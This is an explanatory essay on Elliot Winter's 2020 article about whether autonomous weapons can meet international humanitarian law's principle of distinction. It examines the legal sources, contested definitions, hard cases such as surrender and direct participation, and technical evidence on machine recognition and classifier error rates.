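# Elliot Winter on autonomous weapons and the principle of distinction (2020)

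## The article's question, definitions and conclusion

Elliot Winter's *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020) is a law article about whether armies may use weapons that pick their own targets. Winter was a lecturer at Newcastle University Law School when Cambridge University Press published it online on 7 October 2020. It appears in volume 69 of the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, pages 845 to 876. The article concerns the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties fight a war, whatever their reasons for fighting it. Under distinction, one of its basic rules, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and attack only combatants and military objectives. Combatants are members of a party's armed forces and of certain other groups,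 who may fight and whom the enemy may attack. Winter asks whether a machine acting alone can follow this rule of distinction.

Winter concludes that autonomous weapons cannot yet comply with the principle of distinction. He argues that machines may already be better than people at observing a scene and recognising what is in it, but remain well behind at judging what the scene means. An army that used autonomous weapons at "current levels of technological sophistication" would therefore act unlawfully. Winter expects machines that could comply to arrive within decades, so better engineering could in principle remove his objection, unlike one based on human dignity, the theme of the 2017 article by Ozlem Ulgen that he cites first.

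### The rule and whom it binds

Winter draws the principle of distinction from two 1977 treaties and from customary international law. One of the treaties, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, deals mainly with wars between states. Under its article 48, the parties "shall at all times distinguish" between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and they must direct their operations only against military objectives. Winter's argument is almost entirely about the first of these duties.

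The treaty rules for civil wars are less detailed. Additional Protocol II, which the Centre for International Law reproduces as *1977 Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), provides in article 13(2) that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Article 13(3) removes that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The protocol contains no express duty to distinguish, although the draft from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had included one. This omission makes little practical difference, since nobody can obey a ban on attacking civilians without first working out who the civilians are. A bigger problem is that the protocol applies only where a state's forces fight rebels who hold enough territory to sustain military operations, so it does not cover two militias fighting each other.

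Custom fills that gap and another one. Treaties bind only the states that ratify them, as Henckaerts (2005) explained in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, while customary rules bind every party to a conflict. Additional Protocol I had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of these states have large arms industries or have fought recent wars. If distinction were only a treaty rule, Winter's conclusion would not apply to some of the armies most likely to deploy autonomous weapons.

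A customary rule requires state practice that is "virtually uniform, extensive and representative" and a belief among states that the law requires, forbids or allows that practice. Violations do not undo a rule if other states condemn them or if the violator denies them or makes excuses. Henckaerts notes that such reactions confirm the rule. Using this test, the ICRC spent nearly ten years collecting state practice. Rule 1 of the resulting study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, is the principle of distinction. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to direct attacks only against combatants. According to the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), the customary rule applies in both wars between states and civil wars.

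Winter also cites the military manuals of Britain, Denmark and New Zealand, which count as state practice, and the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. That opinion bears on his subject more directly than the treaties do, because the court concluded from the rule of distinction that states must never use weapons incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. The judges had in mind weapons too crude to aim, such as a missile that might land anywhere in a city. A machine that aims precisely at the wrong person fails differently, so applying the court's words to it requires further argument. Still, Winter's case that the rule binds all sides is the firmest part of the article, because hardly anyone in the dispute over autonomous weapons doubts it. The dispute is about what the rule requires of a machine.

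Three related principles recur in the debate. Military necessity permits the force needed to weaken the enemy's armed forces, unless the law otherwise forbids it. Humanity forbids suffering and destruction beyond what that purpose requires. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Winter rests his case on distinction alone, which makes it narrower than it might have been. A machine could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly and still be unable to judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on an ammunition dump.

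### Which weapons count

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a definition. In 2018 the chair of the expert group there, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, drew up a list of nine characterisations that delegations had put forward. The list appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The entries differ widely. One describes a system that goes into a "complex adaptive self-learning mode" after launch, another describes a rules-based system that can switch to autonomous operation, and a third covers everything from basic automation upwards.

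Winter chooses the definition of a system that "can select and attack targets without human intervention", meaning one that "self-initiates an attack". The wording is close to a definition the ICRC already used, which Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quoted in its account of the Geneva talks. In the ICRC's definition, to select means to search for, detect, identify or track a target, and to attack means to use force against it. Knut Dörmann of the ICRC told the expert group in August 2018 that when a machine starts an attack by itself, there is necessarily uncertainty about where and when the attack will happen and what it will consist of (ICT4Peace, 2018). The officer who launches such a weapon may therefore not know whom it will hit.

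Winter rejects two narrower definitions, which France and Britain proposed in 2016. The French definition required a total absence of human supervision, with no link of communication or control to the chain of command. It would exclude a drone that chose and struck its own targets but reported back to headquarters. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot reach, so almost no weapons would qualify. The British definition required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action accordingly. It would exclude a crude device that fired at anything shaped like a person, although this is just the kind of device that endangers civilians. It would also settle in advance the question Winter examines, because a machine that truly understood a commander's intent would already have much of the judgement he finds missing.

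Winter also sets aside defensive systems already in service, such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor. Read literally, his chosen definition seems to cover at least Phalanx, which can find and engage a missile without a person approving each burst. The Geneva delegations had the same difficulty. Some held that existing weapons were not their subject and others that autonomous weapons were "already in existence", and the United Nations report left open whether such close-in systems belonged in the discussions. Leaving them out makes practical sense, since almost any incoming rocket is a lawful target and intercepting it does not require judging a person's status. But the exclusion also suggests that some machines can lawfully select and attack targets with very little judgement if their surroundings are simple enough.

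A second difficulty is that Winter treats his definition as a demand for "full" autonomy, and reaches a verdict on "fully autonomous weapons", but the definition doesn't require full autonomy. A weapon can meet it by selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, even if a person is watching on a screen and able to stop the attack. Under the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, which Winter cites, human-supervised weapons with an override count as autonomous. The chair's list has a separate entry for "fully-autonomous systems", which work "without any participation of an operator". In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), from April, the British-style entry describes a system that does not depend on human oversight and control. The version in the October report adds that these "may still be present", which explicitly allows for human supervision.

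The October report also records that different functions of one weapon can have different levels of autonomy, and that the system may have no overall level. On a charitable reading, then, "full" could mean fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, even if humans closely control the weapon's other functions. This makes the vocabulary consistent but doesn't resolve the problem with supervised weapons. If a supervisor sees what the weapon sees, understands it and has time to intervene, human judgement is present in the attack, and the machine's lack of it may not matter. The supervisor can't exercise that judgement if the weapon fires within a second of finding a target or has lost contact. Winter's reasoning applies to weapons that nobody can stop in time. His definition also includes supervised weapons, but he doesn't give the further argument they need, about whether the supervisor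 can really exercise judgement.

### Observation, recognition, judgement

To assess whether a machine can follow the rule, Winter identifies three abilities it would need: observation (sensing a scene), recognition (identifying what is in it) and judgement (deciding in context what may be attacked). He adapts these from P. W. Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*, which describes a robot as a combination of sensors that take in the surroundings, processors that decide on a response, and effectors that carry it out.

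The two lists differ: sensors correspond to observation, but Singer's processor has become two abilities, and the effectors have gone. Dropping the effectors makes sense because distinction concerns the choice of a target, not whether the weapon works. The rest of the argument depends on splitting the processor. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a lorry on a road at night. Registering its shape and movement is observation. Labelling it a lorry, perhaps of a given make, is recognition. Whether it may be attacked depends on what it is carrying and for whom, and the same lorry may carry shells one day and flour the next. A sharper picture would not settle that, which is why Winter can accept that machines observe very well and still find them unfit.

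The line between Winter's middle term and "judgement" may not be clear. A system that has learned to tell an army convoy from a food convoy by its spacing, route and escort could be doing either. The expert group tried to treat the features of these technologies as capabilities rather than human qualities, and warned against anthropomorphising them. Winter's middle term is easy to test as a capability, since one can count how often a machine gets the label right. "Judgement" is harder to measure, and the argument depends mostly on it.

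His argument can be set out like this:

1. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and this rule binds every party to every armed conflict.
2. Applying the rule takes observation, recognition and judgement.
3. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so the machine itself must have all three abilities.
4. Machines in 2020 can observe and recognise as well as people or better.
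5. Machines in 2020 are much worse than people at judgement.
6. Therefore the use of fully autonomous weapons, at the level of technology of 2020, would breach the rule of distinction and be unlawful.

The conclusion does not depend on premise 4. If machines were also poor at observing or recognising, the weapons would be unlawful for an additional reason. The premise instead supports Winter's account of where the obstacle lies, and so his expectation that progress on one ability would be enough to change the conclusion.

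The second premise has exceptions, or near exceptions. The April summary from the United Nations describes an underwater vessel, then under development, that carries torpedoes, a sonar and a register of ships. It compares sonar readings with the register and, following a fixed rule, holds or diverts its torpedoes if the ship is civilian. It would still wrongly attack a warship that had surrendered, but at sea, away from crowds, it might need judgement only rarely. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would forbid a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Winter concludes that the law would forbid autonomous weapons in all circumstances, but examples like this one suggest that it would forbid them only in some.

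The third premise is open to dispute because it is unclear whether the duty to distinguish falls on people or on the weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. On one view, the commander meets this duty by choosing a time and place in which the machine's limits do no harm. The 2018 papers contain traces of both positions. The April summary requires the weapon itself to possess "the capability of distinction and proportionality". The October report drops that sentence and keeps only the need to show that weapons can be *used* in accordance with the law. Winter's argument depends on a requirement close to the one in the April summary.

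The argument also skips a step between 5 and 6. Premise 5 is that machine judgement is worse than human judgement ("significantly more limited than our own", in the abstract's words), but the conclusion depends on machine judgement falling below the minimum the law requires of an attacker. Winter therefore has to assume that this minimum is at or near the human level. That is a natural assumption, since the rules were written for human soldiers. But soldiers' judgement varies a great deal, so a machine's could be worse than a good officer's and no worse than a frightened conscript's, and the law does not require soldiers to be right every time.

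## What the law requires in hard cases

Winter has to show that a weapon could detect and label everything correctly and still attack the wrong person. His evidence is that, under the law, people who look alike can differ in status, and one person's status can change while the scene hardly does. For example, the camera on an armed drone watching a valley in wartime might record a soldier in uniform with a rifle, the same soldier lying unconscious an hour later, a herder with a rifle on his shoulder, and someone on a ridge talking on a phone. The software may label all of this correctly, but only the soldier, while he is conscious, is clearly a lawful target.

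In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, a military ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, considers much the same cases and argues that machines can handle more of them than critics such as Winter allow. His general position is that the law governs attacks rather than weapons, but his replies on particular cases can be judged separately.

### Uniforms

Even the standing soldier can be hard to identify. Under article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I, combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Armies usually do this with uniforms, but the law doesn't specify what a uniform looks like. Somebody therefore has to train the machine to recognise what each army wears, and update that training as supplies run short and soldiers improvise.

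The same article makes an exception for an armed combatant who cannot distinguish himself because of the nature of the fighting. He keeps his status if he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. So a guerrilla dressed as a farmer can be a combatant, even if he looks just like a civilian farmer with a rifle.

Winter's example is Crimea in 2014, where Russian troops without insignia took over the peninsula and Moscow at first denied that they were its own. The exception for guerrillas doesn't cover them, because article 44(7) leaves unchanged the normal practice of regular units wearing uniform. Their kit showed that they were soldiers, but not whose. The example therefore doesn't show that combatants can pass for civilians, only that a machine can recognise a soldier correctly without being able to identify whether he belongs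 to the enemy.

A uniform can also mislead by making a protected person look like a lawful target. Army medics and chaplains wear uniforms but are not combatants. Article 42 prohibits attacking an airman who has baled out of a stricken aircraft while he is descending, but it does not protect paratroopers. From the ground, both look like uniformed people parachuting, and the difference is whether they jumped to escape a stricken aircraft.

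Wood replies that in a war between regular armies a machine need only match clothing to a known uniform about as well as a soldier could. He cites Winter's article for the claim that machines can already do this. That seems right for most soldiers on most fronts. But in discussing international wars, Wood assumes armies that wear distinctive dress and fly their colours. He acknowledges that some international wars don't fit this assumption, and his reply on uniforms does little to address those.

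### Surrender and wounds

A soldier who is hors de combat, or out of the fight, is no longer a lawful target. Article 41(2) gives three grounds for this status:

- he is in the power of an adverse party;
- he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender";
- unconsciousness, wounds or sickness have left him incapable of defending himself.

Whichever ground applies, the soldier must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. If he raises his hands and then runs for his own lines, he becomes a target again.

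The unconscious soldier in the valley wears the same uniform as a soldier who can still fight, and perhaps has the same rifle beside him. Whether he is a lawful target depends on whether he can defend himself. A heat sensor could show that he is alive and has not moved for an hour, but it would show much the same for a sniper lying in wait, or for a sleeping soldier, who on the usual reading of the law remains a target. Blood or a missing limb would be further evidence, if the camera could see it. So sensors can provide evidence that a soldier is incapacitated, but often not enough to be sure.

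Wood has a good answer to critics who think a machine would have to read minds to recognise surrender. The treaty requires the person surrendering to express that intention clearly, so the attacker need not guess at it. Soldiers surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, by showing a white flag or by calling out; aircraft waggle their wings and ships lower their flags. Wood argues that machines can recognise such patterns, and cites reports that South Korean sentry guns already recognise some of them.

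The answer is weaker on the condition attached to surrender. A single image can show raised hands, but it takes longer observation to see that the man is not edging towards a weapon or trying to escape. Soldiers also fake surrender, which article 37 lists as an example of perfidy, the crime of betraying an enemy's trust in the law's protection. Human soldiers misjudge this too, but they know surrender can be faked, while a machine that recognises only the gesture does not account for that possibility.

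Wood's answer also depends on a disputed reading of the words "in the power of an adverse party". The ICRC's 1987 commentary counts a "defenceless adversary" as hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. Wood disagrees, arguing that an unarmed person can still kill and that nobody is defenceless until captured or incapacitated. If the commentary is right, a machine that looked only for gestures would miss some protected people, perhaps including a soldier caught in the open by a drone he cannot fight. To avoid this, it would have to assess how helpless a person was, which is close to what Winter means by judgement.

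For Wood, whether soldiers may attack the wounded depends on what the attacker could know. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't, and the law doesn't require him to. Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The rule is named after a German general tried in the Hostages Case after the Second World War. Wood adds that a soldier who keeps shooting remains a target, even if he is terribly wounded.

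This works well for a missile fired from a distance, but less well for a drone that hovers a few metres above a wounded man and has a better view of him than the infantry had. Article 41(1) protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. If the drone captured the necessary image and lacked only the ability to interpret it, it is hard to see why the army using it should get the same allowance as a pilot.

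Wood concedes part of this. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, so he accepts that every autonomous weapon arguably needs some minimal means of recognising people who are hors de combat, or else commanders must use the weapon in a way that avoids the problem, for instance in single strikes that can't hit the people they have just wounded. Beyond that, he leaves the limits to a balance between military necessity and proportionality. But proportionality, as Additional Protocol I defines it, weighs harm to civilians, so it gives a commander no obvious reason to hold back a weapon that will kill wounded enemy soldiers.

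### Civilians who take part in the fighting

The herder is a civilian, so he is a target only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. The treaties do not define direct participation. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a guidance document from 2009, supplies three conditions, and an act must meet all of them. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, restate them in substance like this:

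- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act brings about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that does so.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the specific design of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

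Whether an act meets the causal condition does not depend on how important it is to the attack. Paying for weapons may be indispensable to an attack without being direct participation, while a lookout in an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Planting a roadside bomb also counts as direct participation, but assembling its components does not. States may disagree with these lines, since the ICRC's study is "an expression of solely the ICRC's views", a phrase from its opening pages quoted in JNSLP's *ICRC releases its Direct Participation in Hostilities study* (2009), a notice from a national security law journal.

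Carrying a rifle meets none of the conditions by itself. In many civil wars, people who take no part in the fighting keep guns to protect against thieves. The herder becomes a target if he uses his rifle against one party in support of another, and a camera and a microphone will probably detect it if he starts shooting at soldiers. Building on this, Wood replies that where nobody wears a uniform, human soldiers can't tell fighters from civilians by looking either, and the law often requires them to hold fire until someone acts violently. A machine could follow the same policy by checking whether a person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects.

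This is a strong reply for open attacks, and it answers much of Winter's case against machines. The belligerent nexus is harder to judge, because an act's connection to the war may not be visible even when the violence is. The ICRC warns that defending military personnel or sites against the enemy, which is direct participation, can be hard to distinguish from protecting them against ordinary crime, which is not. A private guard at a fuel depot may fire in the same way in both cases, so whether he is participating directly depends on who the intruders are and why they came.

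The person with the telephone is an even harder case. Winter draws on the 2008 appeal judgment in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav army general whom the court held responsible for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town in December 1991. He compares the examples of direct and indirect participation in hostilities listed by the ICTY (2008), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Sending military information for a belligerent's "immediate use" is direct participation, but gathering and transmitting military information is listed as indirect. Transporting weapons close to combat is direct, while transporting arms and munitions is indirect when it is not close to combat. Acting as a lookout for military forces is direct.

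If the person on the ridge is telling a mortar crew that a convoy has reached the bridge, he is a lawful target for as long as he does it. He probably isn't one if he is counting lorries for a report that headquarters will read next week, and he certainly isn't if he is telling his brother that the road is blocked. He looks the same on camera in all three cases. The difference is what he says and who receives it, which the drone might learn from an intercepted call if it could get one and he was not using a code.

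The contrasts illustrate Winter's point well, but they carry less legal authority than a rule set by a court. The ICTY judges stated in a footnote that their sources were only examples and did not establish the elements of customary law. They took "immediate use" from the 1923 draft rules on air warfare and the entry on gathering information from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, so the two sides of Winter's neatest pair come from texts written more than sixty years apart.

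The test the judges applied was whether the victim was taking part in acts of war intended to cause actual harm to the enemy's personnel or equipment. They required a case-by-case inquiry and noted that participation can stop and start. One victim, Mato Valjalo, drove officials for Dubrovnik's crisis staff. He was unarmed and in civilian clothes, and was a reservist whom the army had not mobilised. A later certificate recorded that he had driven officials "to their war tasks", and he received disabled veteran status. The judges nevertheless upheld the finding that he was not participating, because the shelling had injured him near his home on the way to work and nothing connected what he was doing then to acts of war. His case supports Winter better than the lists do, because it depended on testimony and paperwork that no sensor over Dubrovnik could have gathered.

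Wood grants much of this. He accepts that acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs can be direct participation but "hard to detect". His solution is a cautious program that treats all such people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence. He thus gives up the claim that the machine can tell the lookout from the man calling his brother, and argues instead that it can obey the law without telling them apart.

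### Members of armed groups

Winter does not discuss the possibility that the herder belongs to an armed group and is minding his animals between operations. In a civil war, the ICRC does not count someone as a civilian if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in an organised armed group that involves directly participating in hostilities. A member with this function is a target even when he is doing nothing hostile, and a trained recruit can have it before his first attack. People who fight only now and then regain their protection in between. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight.

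An attacker may recognise such a member by a uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons, or by repeated participation that shows a standing role. The decisive fact about the herder may therefore be what he did last month. This would have been one of Winter's better examples, because a clearer view of the present scene would not help. A machine with months of surveillance data might be well placed to notice repetition, but deciding whether the repetition amounts to a continuous role still requires interpretation, and a mistake would expose a civilian to attack at any hour. Wood mentions these members in a footnote and relies on direct participation when membership is unclear, which avoids that mistake but means that some lawful targets are not attacked.

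### Objects

Winter gives civilian objects little more than a footnote. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for military objectives. An object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature, which a camera can usually establish. A bridge may contribute by its location, a van by what it carries, and a school by its purpose once an army plans to move in. The second part of the test depends on the course of the fighting, since destroying a bridge may offer an advantage while troops need to cross it but not a week later.

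Wood calls distinction between objects in regular warfare "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". He is mostly right about tanks and combat aircraft, though he admits that an anti-tank weapon may mistake farm or building machinery for armour, and that a missile homing on radar may hit a civilian station. Civilian vehicles are a harder case. His own footnotes report that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used them for supplies, assaults and evacuating the wounded, and a machine could correctly recognise a van without being able to determine which of these it was being used for.

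Winter says little about objects, so he leaves out examples that would support his argument as well as some that would weaken it. According to Wood, most autonomous weapons in use or under development are meant to destroy equipment. If commanders use such a weapon only where military vehicles are the only ones present, many of the difficulties about civilians do not arise, but surrendering crews and wounded people nearby would still need to be considered.

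### What to do in doubt

When an attacker is unsure whether a person is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Winter cites article 50(3) for this rule, but it is in article 50(1); article 50(3) provides that the presence of some non-civilians does not deprive a population of its civilian character. The citation error does not weaken his argument, but the rule itself might if designers built it into the weapon.

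Suppose the drone is set to hold fire whenever it cannot reliably identify a target. It leaves the person with the telephone alone and ignores the herder until he opens fire. Some lawful targets escape, but this doesn't breach the principle of distinction, because the law permits attacks on fighters without requiring them. The machine would only need to detect that a case was hard, which is less demanding than deciding it correctly. Some uses of these weapons that Winter's conclusion rules out would then be lawful.

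The requirement is still demanding, because software can be confident and wrong. In one of Wood's hypothetical cases, a drone mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. A setting that responds only to the machine's uncertainty would not catch either error. Article 50(1) also gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. Engineers who require 95 per cent confidence rather than 99 have made a decision about risk to civilians before the weapon is launched.

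The rule also does not cover every case in the valley. It applies when there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, and the unconscious soldier plainly isn't one. Article 41 does not presume that a motionless soldier is hors de combat, so designers would have to add a separate instruction for him. Article 52(3) presumes that houses, schools and other objects normally used by civilians are not serving the military, which helps with a school but less with a vehicle of uncertain type.

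Caution can also be a military disadvantage. A drone patrolling alone can wait for someone to shoot first, because its owner risks losing only the drone. If it is guarding a convoy, waiting may let the lookout finish his call and the mortar crew open fire. Its commander would then have a strong reason to accept a lower level of confidence. The lower that level is, the more the weapon's lawfulness depends on the judgement Winter says it lacks.

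## The technical evidence: experiments, company claims and forecasts

Winter's claim that machines recognise well but judge badly is an engineering claim. He supports it with published experiments, company figures and surveys of experts, which deserve different amounts of trust. Anyone can check an experiment against its published method, but a percentage in an advertisement usually comes without one, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2062.

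### Published experiments

The earliest experiment tested a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected a neural network to seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network received only the screen images, the score, a signal when a game ended and the list of possible moves. It learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each move would eventually bring, and then usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It beat an expert human player at three of the seven games, averaging 168 points at Breakout to the expert's 31, but at Seaquest it averaged 1,705 points to the expert's 28,010. The researchers said the program did badly at Seaquest and two other games because they require strategies that extend over a long time.

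Winter wrongly says that the input in this experiment was only four colours and that the method is secret. Mnih and colleagues converted the console's 128-colour picture to shades of grey, shrank it, and gave the network the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show the full state of the game. Winter probably took the number four from these frames. Mnih and colleagues also published the algorithm step by step, with the layers of the network and the main training settings.

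According to the published details, the program processed only every fourth frame to save time. In Space Invaders this made the blinking lasers invisible, so the researchers switched to every third frame. They could fix the problem because they could see the lasers themselves. A weapon's sensor settings could hide a signal of surrender in the same way, and its software would be unable to report what it had missed.

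The second experiment Winter discusses is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. AlphaGo planned at a superhuman level, but its win is weak evidence about observation or recognition because it received the board position as data. It never had to work out which stones belonged to its opponent, whereas identifying the enemy is often the hardest part for a soldier.

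The breast-screening system is Winter's best evidence on recognition, because its developers compared it with professionals doing their ordinary work. Scott McKinney and colleagues (2020) ran it on past mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they knew. Its false-positive rate was lower than that of the original human readings by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data. Its false-negative rate was lower by 9.4 points on the American data and 2.7 on the British.

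A larger British study had more mixed results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of a Google system on 115,973 mammograms. The system caught 54.1 per cent of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 95.2 per cent for the human, so it raised slightly more false alarms. When 12 sites then ran it on 9,266 new cases, the data differed enough from the earlier set that the threshold for flagging a case had to be recalibrated.

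An army would struggle to run this kind of test. Mammograms show the same part of the body in standard positions, patients don't try to fool the software, and later diagnoses reveal most of its mistakes. After an air strike, often nobody establishes whether a person killed was a fighter, so the army lacks the correct answers it would need to train the software or measure its errors. Hospitals can also keep people in the process, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks without a second opinion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied the use of AI for the second opinion, followed by arbitration.

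### Company claims

PatScan, from the Canadian company Patriot One, is meant to detect concealed weapons. Winter's figure for it, 94.7 per cent, comes from a promotional graphic and may well be a confidence score, the number such software often displays beside an object it has labelled.

Confidence is the score a program gives to a single guess. Accuracy is the share of its guesses that are right, measured over many cases where the testers know the answer. A program that labelled every umbrella a rifle with 94.7 per cent confidence would have an accuracy of zero on umbrellas. The two numbers match only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the guesses it makes with 95 per cent confidence are right. Engineers have to test for this again whenever conditions change.

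In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused another company selling AI weapon screening, Evolv Technologies, of making false claims about its scanners, including that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The complaint cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. They are not direct evidence about PatScan, but they are a good reason not to treat a vendor's figure as a measurement.

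The 94.78 per cent figure for the Chinese company Malong is a genuine accuracy score from WebVision, a 2017 contest in which programs sorted web photographs into 1,000 categories. However, the contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses, whereas a weapon has to act on one guess.

Winter's other two examples are closer to demonstrations. The American company Exyn makes drones that map mines and other enclosed spaces. The drones are good evidence that machines can observe a place, but not that they can tell who is in it. A Danish project trained software to spot weeds in photographs of fields, which is hard because seedlings look alike and their leaves overlap. Once the software has identified a plant, the farmer knows whether to spray it, whereas recognising a herder with a rifle does much less to establish whether he is a lawful target.

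### Recognition in war

The breast-screening results support Winter's claim of human parity for one well-defined task. Recent tests on military images suggest that the claim does not extend to recognition in general. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles taken from three videos of Ukraine. It had to sort them by function, for example into armoured personnel carriers, military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The researchers linked the variation to video quality.

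Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detection models on 3,316 frames filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so it could not have been in the models' training data. The best model scored nearly 30 per cent average precision, which measures both how many objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct. All the models performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. The task was easier than distinction because the test put tanks and family cars in the same class, "vehicle".

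The results are a reason to doubt that scores on clear photographs carry over to combat. They don't prove that machines are worse than soldiers, because neither team trained its models on military images for these tests or reported how well people did on the same pictures. Models trained on an army's own data should do better.

Even if machines did match people, a highly accurate classifier could still mistake many civilians for fighters. If 20 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians would, on average, correctly identify 19 fighters and mistake 49 civilians for fighters.

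| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 people the classifier flags, or 28 per cent, are fighters. In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the classifier's accuracy on fighters and *c* its accuracy on civilians, the share of flagged people who are fighters is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). If 900 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. In the original district, it would have to classify civilians correctly 99.9 per cent of the time for about 95 per cent of those flagged to be fighters.

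The same thing happens in medicine. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, researchers in Norway looked at the 3 per cent of examinations that the software rated most suspicious, about 30,500. These included 5,215 cancers, about two thirds of all those in the study, but roughly five out of six of the examinations in this group were not cancer cases.

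A soldier who was right 95 per cent of the time would produce the same table, so the example doesn't refute Winter's claim of parity. But a commander cannot work out from accuracy alone how many civilians a weapon would attack, because that also depends on who is in the area. A weapon that fires at everyone it flags would attack 49 civilians in this example, whereas a flag in breast screening leads to further examination.

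### The single-objective argument

Winter also argues that every AI system so far has pursued a single objective, such as winning at Go, whereas distinction requires balancing military necessity against humanity. The claim about AI systems was already doubtful in 2020, because Diederik Roijers and colleagues had published a survey in 2013 of research on machines that make sequences of decisions with several conflicting objectives. Even Winter's breast-screening example involves two goals, finding cancers and avoiding false alarms, and the choice of threshold sets the trade-off between them.

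He has a point if he means that training usually reduces everything to one number. A common method is a weighted sum, such as military gain minus *w* times civilian harm. Say attack A has a gain of 10 and a harm of 3, while attack B has a gain of 6 and no harm. If *w* is 1, A scores 7 and B scores 6, so the machine chooses A. If *w* is 2, A scores 4 and the machine chooses B. But a large enough gain will outweigh the harm at any fixed weight.

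Alternatively, the machine can maximise one goal under a limit on another. It first discards every attack whose harm exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining attack with the highest gain. If the limit is zero, it never chooses A, however valuable the target becomes.

How designers score losses also matters. When Mnih and colleagues trained a program to play Atari games, they scored every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, and they acknowledged that this kept the program from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. A weapon trained this way would count a broken window and a child's death as equal losses.

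Distinction forbids a commander to direct an attack at civilians, however great the military advantage. The balancing Winter has in mind mostly belongs to proportionality, which applies only once the target is lawful. Drinkall (2025) divides the two principles this way in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. A designer could therefore program distinction into a machine as a ban on attacking anyone it has not identified as a lawful target. The difficulty would be in identifying lawful targets, not in the number of objectives.

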